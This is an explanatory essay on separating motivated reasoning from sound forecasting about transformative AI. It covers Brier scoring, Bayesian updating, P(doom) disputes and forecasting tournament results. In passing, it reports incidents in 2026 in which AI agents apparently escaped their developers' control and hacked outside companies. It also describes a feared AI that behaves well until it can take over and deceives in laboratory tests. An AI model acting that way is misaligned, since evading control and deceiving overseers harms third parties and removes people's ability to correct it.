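# How to distinguish motivated reasoning about transformative technology from sound forecasting

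## What motivated reasoning is and what a sound forecast requires

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased toward what the reasoner wants to believe, usually without the reasoner noticing. People constantly accuse one another of it in the dispute over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In the autumn of 2026, doubters said that AI companies talked about human extinction because it made their products sound powerful and so helped sell them. People who took the danger seriously replied that the doubters were stubbornly defending old predictions or had AI companies of their own to protect.

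Even if both explanations are correct, a listener still doesn't know how likely the catastrophe is. Yet forecasts about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, already influence investment, legislation and people's choice of career. Anyone who has to act on such a forecast needs a way to tell whether it came from evidence or from a wish, and some idea of how much the answer matters.

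### Kunda's account

The standard account of how wishes affect reasoning comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of several decades of experiments by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). Kunda defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning, and distinguishes two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. Both goals work by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference come to mind. An accuracy goal leads people to use the rules that seem most appropriate to the problem, while a directional goal leads them to use those most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

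People who want to reach a particular conclusion still cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can build one, or as Kunda puts it, "only to the extent that reason permits". For example, a student who wants to expect good results at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may work out a theory of why a certain personality suits academic work. The conclusion then feels justified, but the student does not notice that the same memory holds enough material to support the opposite view. When people face strong opposing arguments, they often do give up the conclusion they wanted.

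So a forecast can come with many reasons that seem good and still be motivated, because people who want a conclusion to be true look for reasons to believe it.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the goal of being right and the goal of reaching a particular answer as separate quantities, so a person can hold both strongly. Researchers usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the second, directional goal outweighs the first. The bias may enter when people search their memory, choose what to read, or judge what they have read. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which the effect on memory is small, and describes judging as the clearest instance. One proposed explanation for bias in judging is that people accept welcome findings with little scrutiny but examine unwelcome ones until they find a flaw. For example, a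 forecaster might accept a welcome AI benchmark result from its headline but search the appendix of an unwelcome one for errors.

Motivated reasoning differs from lying in that a liar knows the statement is false, whereas Kunda's reasoners do not realise that their goals have biased their search. Accusations about AI often conflate the two. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rebuts the story that companies play up the danger to raise their share price or to win regulations that shut out competitors. Part of his evidence is that Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, took part in a discussion of the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before the company existed. This counts heavily against a plot, but a sincere belief held in 2013 could still have been motivated by some other wish. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to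 die, but not from AI*, alleges something nearer to motivated reasoning when he writes that the technology companies cultivated a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a third claim, that the warnings help to sell the product, "intentional or not". This claim is about the effect of the warnings, so it could be true even if everyone who issued a warning had reasoned flawlessly.

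A forecaster with no stake in the answer can still be badly wrong. Some mistakes are ordinary errors, such as misreading a chart, lacking a fact or multiplying wrongly, and the forecaster is usually glad to have them corrected. Others are systematic biases that don't come from wanting a particular answer. In anchoring, a number that a person has just seen pulls their estimate toward it, so someone who hears "2030" before guessing when a technology will arrive tends to guess nearer to 2030. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people anchored less when they expected others to evaluate their judgments. But wanting to be right did not remove hindsight bias, or the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Wanting to be right helps only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better. In one experiment it made matters worse, because irrelevant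 information made predictions less extreme, and this effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions.

### Four pulls

Almost any preference can give someone a directional goal. Hutmacher and colleagues mention the wish to keep one's beliefs consistent, think well of oneself, gain materially, save effort, and keep enjoying what one enjoys. In arguments about AI, four motives recur: money and career, identity, community, and emotional need. Each can lead someone toward alarm or doubt.

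Money is the motive critics cite first. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering share offerings that Serazio describes as worth a trillion dollars, and a belief in immensely powerful AI is convenient for anyone who holds their stock. On the other side, Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning and says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Careers can also bias people, though with less money at stake. A commentator with a large audience for debunking AI, or for warning about it, has something to lose by changing sides.

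Identity, as a motive, is the wish to remain the kind of person you believe you are, which for public figures includes not having been wrong in public. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) tells the psychologist Steven Pinker that he is "just being stubborn" in his doubts about AI progress, which go back to 2019. Ball's charge about genius also concerns identity, but it applies to people with high expectations of AI. Someone who expects to build the most consequential machine in history has something to lose if the machine turns out to be ordinary.

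Community here means the good opinion of friends and colleagues, where that opinion depends on sharing a view. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) quotes Alexander's complaint that Pinker had helped spread the idea that people fear AI because they are male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker disputes the charge and replies that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Whoever is right, such remarks target a social circle rather than an argument. University departments and magazines whose members dislike the technology industry can exert the same social pressure toward doubt.

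Emotional needs include fear, hope, and the desire for reassurance or for a life that matters. A forecast of disaster may fit an anxious person's feelings. Someone who badly wants an ordinary future for their children has a reason to find the sceptics persuasive. The title of Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, hints at this second case, since "denier" suggests a refusal to look. But Futrelle's argument rests on a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their developers' control and hacked outside companies, and a reader can assess those incidents without considering the doubters' feelings.

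The four motives overlap, and psychologists disagree about whether they are distinct. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study on the harms of coffee may be protecting a pleasure or a self-image as a coffee drinker. Hutmacher and colleagues report the argument that material and practical goals bias people only to the extent that they involve the self-concept, but do not resolve it. An engineer with shares in an AI company probably also has friends there and a sense of vocation. The list helps identify possible sources of bias, but it doesn't measure how strongly each one biases a person.

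### What makes a forecast sound

A sound forecast starts with a claim that someone can check, with a date and a written rule for deciding whether it came true. "The official US unemployment rate will exceed 10% in at least one month before the end of 2028" meets this standard, while "AI will change everything" does not. The forecaster gives the claim a probability, say 15%, and supports it with reasons based on evidence, so that a reader can see which facts would change the number. The forecaster revises the probability when new evidence arrives.

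Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored against what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

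The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards forecasts that tell one case from another. For each question, take the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared difference, averaged over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score measures the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster whose enthusiasm raises the estimate to 90%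 will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%. Over enough questions, wishful thinking that distorts a forecaster's probabilities therefore worsens the average score, even if no one has identified the wish behind it.

Revision has its own arithmetic, Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

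A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the claim that AI will be doing most of the work in some profession by 2030, which is odds of 1 to 4. A study then reports a result that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. A second study is equally strong in the other direction, with a likelihood ratio of one third, so the odds return to 1 to 4, or 20%.

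Suppose two other people also start at 20% and read the same two studies, but care about the answer. One hopes the claim is true, so she accepts the first study, finds some fault in the second and ignores it, and finishes at 43%. The other hopes it is false and does the reverse, which leaves him with odds of 1 to 12, or about 8%. Each read both studies and dismissed only one, for reasons that may have sounded respectable, yet they finish 35 percentage points apart on evidence that should have cancelled out. People who don't care about the answer can also finish far apart because they started with different priors, and psychologists have had to design special experiments to distinguish the two cases.

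### Motive and truth

A motivated forecast can be right. A founder may believe in the company's product because the mortgage depends on it, and the product may still work. Serazio, who is suspicious of the sales pitch, grants that "the risks can be real". Forecasters without a motive can also be wrong, through bad luck, thin evidence or biases that good intentions don't remove. Evidence of a motive therefore bears first on how far to trust the forecaster's weighing of the evidence, which is a separate question from whether the event will happen. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes a similar view. Its writer, who declares a commitment to the AI community and to open source, finds it useful to understand people's motives but gives the most weight to arguments about substance.

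The two questions are unusually hard to keep separate when the subject is AI. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, motivated reasoning seems to be most common when information is ambiguous and open to interpretation, and contact with reality is one thing that limits it. Someone who wrongly believes they are a talented athlete will find out at their first race, but someone with a theory about the 2040s can keep it for decades. Short-range forecasts about AI can be checked, sometimes quickly. Alexander recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted whether larger language models would overcome their failures on simple sums about trophies on a table, and that GPT-4 then solved them easily. Such results are relevant to the longer-range claims but don't settle them.

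There are also few comparable events. A forecaster who wants a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases, can compare AI with the industrial revolution, electricity, nuclear weapons or earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI itself. These comparisons give very different base rates, and the choice among them is loose enough that the forecaster's wishes can determine it.

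The stakes are also personal for nearly everyone involved. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic whom Futrelle quotes, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Scoring is a weak test of such a forecast. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to score it. If the decade passes safely, a person who said 10% scores 0.01 and a person who said 1% scores 0.0001, a difference too small to notice among the results of a few dozen other questions.

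A careful reader therefore starts with the forecast and turns to the forecaster later. The reader first restates the view as a claim that can be checked and looks up the record of whoever holds it. The next step is to consider innocent explanations for disagreement, then look for signs of bias, first in the argument and then in the person's circumstances. After that, the reader looks at what the forecaster did to correct for bias and compares the forecast with those of opponents, crowds and markets on the same question. The reader can decide how much weight to give a charge of motivated reasoning, and how much to give the forecast, only after these steps.

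## Making a view about AI checkable and scoring the record

Claims like "AI will change everything soon" and "AI is hype" can't be proven wrong, because they have no date and no measure.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran into forecasts that were too vague to check when he studied expert commentators. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) gives the example of a pundit who warns that an imaginary country "may soon be facing a currency crisis". The warning sounds authoritative, but the pundit hasn't said what counts as a crisis or when it has to happen. Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waited to see whether it came true.

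### From slogan to question

The claim that AI will change everything soon could be about the economy, science or how children learn to write. "AI will transform the US economy by 2030" specifies the economy and a date, but "transform" is so loose that both sides could already have claimed victory in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July of that year, which a believer could call a transformation. It also reports no large effects on GDP or employment, which a doubter could cite as evidence that no transformation had happened.

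A better version uses a number that neither side controls, such as growth in GDP. "US real GDP will grow by at least 6% in some year before 2032" is close. But the US economy grew by about 6% in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic, so an ordinary rebound from a recession might be enough. Asking for two such years in a row removes most of that risk:

> Will US real GDP grow by at least 6% in each of two consecutive calendar years from 2027 to 2031? The answer will come from the annual growth rates that the Bureau of Economic Analysis shows on 1 May 2032.

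The rule sets a date because statisticians revise growth figures for years. It doesn't require AI to be the cause, because the two sides would then argue about what caused the boom, and a boom this large is unlikely to have another cause. The believer might now give a probability of 25% and a doubter 1%. If the believer refuses the question because she expects AI to transform science long before it affects GDP, her original claim was narrower than it sounded, and she can propose a question about science.

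"AI is hype" could mean that the systems can't do what their makers claim, that investors have overpaid, or that customers will tire of paying. "The AI bubble will burst by 2029" doesn't separate these. A doubter would point to the first steep fall in a chipmaker's shares, and a believer would answer that more people use AI than ever. Both could be right, as they were about the internet after 2000, when share prices collapsed and use kept growing. If the doubter means that customers will tire of paying, the question might be:

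> Will OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue for the last quarter of 2028, multiplied by four, be below $100 billion? The answer comes from the companies' published accounts. If either company publishes none by 30 June 2029, the latest estimate from the research group Epoch AI replaces them. If another firm has bought either company, only the revenue of the acquired business counts.

The threshold is the July 2026 level, so "yes" means that revenue has not grown in two and a half years. A doubter who expects customers to leave might say 40%, while a believer might say 3%. The doubter could object that some of this revenue comes from start-ups spending their investors' money, so it may not fall until the investment stops. In that case, he should argue for a later date before anyone makes a forecast.

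Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, make clearer forecasting questions because the result is a percentage. In *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, forecasters predict what any system's best accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, will be on fixed dates. One ruling settles both this question and a matching one on another platform. The rules still have to cover details such as whether a system may use a calculator. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), people on prediction markets constantly game resolution criteria.

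Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, is hard to define precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a question that avoids defining it by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This should produce a clear answer, but forecasters are then partly predicting Bostrom's judgment.

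A precise question can still be the wrong one. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that the clear-cut questions in forecasting tournaments don't reflect how messy real situations are. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Beyond the Forecast*, argues that most of the important choices are made when someone forces the world into a form that a machine can grade, and that everything afterwards is mechanical. Motivated reasoning can therefore affect the choice of question too. Someone who wants AI to be a big deal will prefer benchmarks, where progress has been fast, and someone who doesn't will prefer GDP, where little has happened. A fair test of either person includes some questions the other would have picked.

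### Claims that cannot resolve in time

The claim "AI will cause human extinction by 2100" specifies a date and a measurable outcome, but Harford points out that waiting to see who was right is not fully satisfactory. Forecasters can instead look for earlier events that would be more likely if the claim were true, and write down beforehand how much each would change their minds.

Suppose a person gives 10% to extinction by 2100 and picks as a signpost an accident before 2029 in which an AI system outside its developer's control does at least $1 billion of damage. She thinks the accident has a 30% chance and would raise her estimate to 17%. Arithmetic then fixes what she must do if the accident doesn't happen, because her present estimate has to equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by their chances:

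10% = 0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × 7%

If 2029 arrives without the accident, she has to come down to 7%. If she would go up to 17% after an accident but stay at 10% after quiet years, the average is 12.1%, and that should be her estimate today. A doubter breaks the same rule by counting quiet years as evidence of safety but dismissing any accident as the sort of thing that happens with new technology. Writing down both numbers makes it harder to count only the welcome result.

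The two sides must also give a signpost different probabilities. If worried people give the accident a 60% chance and doubters give it 20%, the accident would favour the worried view by 3 to 1, and its absence would favour the doubters by 2 to 1. If both give it 30%, neither result helps. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that many short-run questions in the institute's 2022 tournament had this problem. Experts and generalists expected the same near-term results but disagreed strongly about extinction. To address this, the institute has opponents agree in advance on near-term questions whose answers would change their views, as it did in a 2023 study.

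Harford describes another source of signposts, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which Tetlock takes part. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. We can observe whether the smaller disasters happen, which may help us judge the chance of the larger ones. But someone who fears an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over would expect years without such disasters first, and should name a different signpost, perhaps one about deception in laboratory tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn which early results predict later ones.

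In June 2025 Valentine posted *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI catastrophe. Valentine proposed that if 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today", the community should pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. Valentine suspected that old emotional pain was making the danger seem to grow every year while the disaster stayed just around the corner, but acknowledged that this might be wrong and asked for an honest way to check.

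Committing in public 31 months ahead was a good idea, but the test was weak, and Valentine admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". By the autumn of 2026, whether the phrase still applied depended on what one measured. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Judged by those results, the situation is nothing like June 2025, but someone who looks at GDP and employment can honestly say that it feels much the same.

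One commenter also objected to the date. He said most of the people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of them. Valentine hadn't known this, and hoped people would find ways to make more of their predictions falsifiable sooner. Differing definitions caused part of the confusion. Another commenter noted that people cite a Metaculus forecast of January 2027 as evidence that experts expect human-level AI within a few years, although the question is about "weakly general AI", a lower standard.

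If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, how much people should change their views depends on what they predicted. Suppose one person in 2025 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 and an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. Ruling out arrival before 2029 leaves 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points on arrival by 2040, so that chance falls from 80% to 60%. For someone who gave 15% and 70%, it leaves 55 of 85 points, so the chance falls only to about 65% and they have much less to reconsider.

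Other replies offered measurable signs that don't depend on how the situation feels. One suggested that growth in the computing power used to train AI would slow substantially by around 2030 unless transformative AI had arrived, so 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to take stock. Another pointed to whether anyone would start building five-gigawatt training systems by 2027 or 2028.

### The dispute over P(doom)

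P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. The term was already years old when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted on 8 September 2026 that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) reported that the post drew more than 150 million views within two days. Hubinger reposted it in agreement and gave his estimate of more than 10%.

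In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls an estimated probability of human extinction from AI "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that it rests on no measurement and that no agreed method exists for producing it. The estimates in her table of public figures range from above 0% for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches about extinction better than anyone else's.

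Harford mostly questions what P(doom) estimates are for. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. People also make predictions for small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, so their numbers may not be attempts at accuracy. Even an accurate number may not help. Harford retells the story of planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered that people might want it in laptops and game consoles. He thinks preventing disaster deserves serious conversation, but doubts that trading P(doom) estimates is a good way to start it.

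In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) makes a more political objection. He writes that charts and simulations give forecasts of doom an "illusory objectivity", and that once a question looks technical, people without the approved expertise lose their say in decisions that affect them. He also argues that scenarios of AI takeover are "design documents, not forecasts", because they are assembled from what engineers and executives already plan to build. He thinks the forecasters' circle wants a machine god and predicts one because of that wish. This charge of motivated reasoning fits company founders who announce plans for superintelligence better than it fits the many people who give high estimates of doom and are asking the companies to stop.

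Stating numbers is still useful. Two people can agree that a risk is "serious" without noticing that one means 1% and the other means 50%, and a government deciding what to spend on prevention needs to know which they mean. Readers can also check a stated number for consistency, as with the 10% and the accident above, and see later whether the forecaster revised it when the evidence changed. The lack of data isn't a reason to prefer low estimates, either. If it leaves nobody with grounds for saying 10%, the same is true of 0%, and a person who ignores the risk is acting as if it were close to 0%.

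A probability estimate needs a date and a definition. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, but Shendruk's article at one point changes the forecast by restating it as "by 2030", which is nearer to Coxon's wording. Very small probabilities need particular caution. Morris notes that people tend to treat them as zero until someone asks about them, and then to overstate them, so the difference between one person's 0.1% and another's 0.01% may reflect how they were asked.

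Some forecasts of doom cover a short enough period to score. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Alex Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 gave "maybe 20%" to the possibility that within a year AI misalignment would keep people from going about life normally. The wording covers death, enslavement and "collateral damage", including major wars, so someone would have to decide which wars count, but the answer will probably be obvious by November 2027. A normal year wouldn't refute the 20% forecast, but it would slightly favor someone who had said 1%. That person would have given the normal year a 99% chance and Shlegeris 80%, a ratio of about 1.24. A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally credible would now put 55% on the 1% forecast being the better one. After five normal years with the same forecasts each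 year, the ratio would be 2.9 and the reader would be at 74%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to score people with opposing views on catastrophe began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of work by 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts that participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written reasons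 that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the experts were more pessimistic than the other forecasters, most of all about AI in the long run, and that neither side materially changed the other's views through debate.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on these questions. The gap between the most and the least accurate group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen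 or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

The groups differed more on AI. Both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on four tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the last row is the gold-medal standard that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

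| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio between the two groups' views of AI. If the first three results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 17, and a reader who started at 50% that the experts understood AI progress better than the other group would end at about 95%.

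The three results weren't independent, because one improvement in language models can raise scores on mathematics, exams and reading together. Models improved faster than expected, and multiplying the ratios counts that surprise three times. At the other extreme, suppose each group thought the three results were as closely linked as its own probabilities allowed. The chance of all three would then equal the lowest of the group's three probabilities, which is 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters. The ratio would be about 3, and the same reader would end at 75%. The groups gave a separate probability for each benchmark, so we can't tell exactly where the ratio falls between 3 and 17, but it is well below 17.

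Other results also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt found in an experiment from 2021 to 2023 that experts in his field and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark scores at first. The experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, before the end of the year. According to Todd, it seems to have solved one in September.

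The institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold a consistently different view from the least accurate, so these results don't give a reader a better forecasters' view of extinction to adopt. This is a weak test, because 38 questions can't separate people of similar skill very well and many of them had little to do with extinction. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) also warns that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The next large set of answers is due in 2030, including the answer to the question about Bostrom, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%.

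### What a record can show about motive

Errors that nearly all lean one way don't by themselves show what a forecaster wanted. The superforecasters were too low on all four AI results in the table, perhaps because they wanted AI to be ordinary, but bad luck is also a reasonable explanation. An unbiased forecaster has an even chance of being too low on any one question, and so a 1 in 16 chance of being too low on four independent ones. The chance is higher here because the four results shared a cause.

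Forecasters can also err in the same direction because they share a wrong model. Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow, although he had argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030 and had no obvious wish to understate progress. He says this was partly because he had placed his forecasts about halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow, expecting a system that had gone from 2% to 4% to go from 10% to 12%, when the comparable step is from 10% to 20%. Anyone using the same method would have erred in the same direction, whatever they hoped for. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

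The tournament's questions on climate technology make it even harder to attribute the forecasters' errors to motive. Both groups were too optimistic on these questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So the superforecasters weren't simply inclined to underestimate new technology. A critic could still say that they hoped for clean energy and disliked AI, but could have explained the opposite errors by motive just as easily. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

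People with an obvious stake don't always have the worst record. AI company leaders stand to gain financially from fast progress, and Todd finds that they were the main group to be too optimistic, as you would expect given their motive, but only slightly. Someone who read their six-month predictions as meaning six to 18 months would have done well, and better than someone who trusted the superforecasters. Todd has an interest in this finding because it supports the case he made in 2025, though the benchmark scores and revenues behind it are public.

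In *The Reverent in the Right* (2026), Recht points out that automating coding was already in Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2021, so the company was carrying out a plan when it came true. AI leaders who control billions of dollars can make their forecasts more likely to come true, so their accuracy is a weaker sign that they weigh evidence well. It still shows that the technology could be built, which many doubters had denied. Recht adds in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026) that predicting well doesn't prove that a person understands the system. A good record on next year's benchmarks may come from extending a trend line, which doesn't show whether the resulting systems will obey people.

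A forecaster's record is better evidence about motive when it also covers questions on which the forecaster has nothing to gain. Suppose an investor in AI is well calibrated on elections and energy prices but gives 90% to AI milestones that happen 60% of the time. General overconfidence can't explain the difference, but motivated reasoning or a simple misunderstanding of AI could. If the investor is well calibrated on AI too, there is little sign that the investment has biased forecasts of that kind, and a critic who brings it up needs other evidence that it distorts the investor's longer-range forecasts.

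## Why disagreement alone does not reveal a motive

When two people read the same news about AI and end up further apart, each may conclude that the other didn't read it honestly. Neither has a track record on long-range questions, so critics look at how the other side reacts to evidence. These reactions are weaker evidence of a motive than they seem, because a person with a motive and a person with a different prior can respond to evidence in the same way.

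### A motive can act like a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio. If we take logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds a further term for what the person wants:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + *φ* × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is how much the person wants the claim to be true, *m*₀ is how much they want it to be false, and *φ* (phi) is how susceptible they are to these wishes. If *φ* is zero, the last term disappears and the person follows Bayes' rule. The economist Thaler uses the formula for beliefs about whether a news source is truthful, but it works for any claim. Without the logarithms, a motive multiplies the odds by some number, as a piece of evidence does.

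Suppose a neutral reading of the evidence gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2032. An investor in AI companies wants this to happen, and her wish triples her odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. She then reads a study with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her odds to 6 to 4, or 60%. Her neighbour has no investments and no preference about the outcome, but years of work in office software have led him to 43% too. He reads the same study and also ends at 60%.

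If a later study halves the odds, both of them return to 43%. No further evidence will separate their estimates, as long as her wish stays the same and affects her estimate only once. They differ in how they first arrived at 43%, and their later reactions don't show that.

Her wish might instead affect how she weighs the study, so that she treats a likelihood ratio of 2 as if it were 6. Starting from 20%, she would again reach 60%. An honest reader who started at 20% would also reach 60% if he had good reasons to put the ratio at 6, even though most people put it at 2.

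The political scientist Andrew Little gives a general version of this result in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In his model, people want to be right but also want to reach a particular answer. Every motivated person in the model has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no motive and a different prior who holds the same beliefs after any evidence. This is because the motive and the prior both multiply the odds, as in the example above, so we can combine them into a single prior before any evidence arrives.

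This means people's reactions to evidence can't prove that they have a motive. If AI enthusiasts raise their forecasts after a benchmark result and doubters don't, the two groups may have started with different beliefs about what benchmarks measure. Little's result holds even if a critic watches both groups respond to many pieces of evidence.

The result also means that a possible rational explanation for someone's view doesn't rule out a motive. A doubter may coherently explain that the benchmark rewards skills which matter little in real offices. But a motivated doubter could give the same explanation, and Little's result guarantees that some set of honest starting beliefs would fit his behaviour. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in AI systems that analyse data, and recommends examining the steps of the analysis instead of its conclusion.

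*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which respondents who wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible held very different technical beliefs from those who said we should never build artificial general intelligence. Their wishes may have influenced their beliefs, but the influence may equally have run the other way, since someone who sincerely thinks AI will be easy to control has a good reason to want it soon. Reading short texts about AI risk didn't change respondents' beliefs significantly, which could mean that they were stubborn or that they were well informed and had met the arguments before.

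The kind of motive still matters. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that a motive that only shifts the prior does less harm in the long run, because enough shared evidence eventually brings people together. If evidence favours the claim about office jobs by 100 to 1, someone who started at 20% reaches 96% and someone who started at 43% reaches 99%. Shared evidence does not limit the harm in this way when a motive makes people reject unwelcome evidence.

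### Disagreement about whom to trust

People also differ in which sources they believe, which can look a lot like motivated reasoning. Researchers have studied this most closely for climate change, where many explain the divide between American Democrats and Republicans by saying that Republicans reject science they don't like. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reviewed the evidence for this explanation and found it weak, because nearly all of it also fits people who want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible.

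In one experiment, participants read that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message increased belief among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject, but not among Republicans who knew a lot. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting their view, or they may have known enough about the dispute to have formed a low opinion of climate scientists, in which case a statement from those scientists would give them little reason to change their minds.

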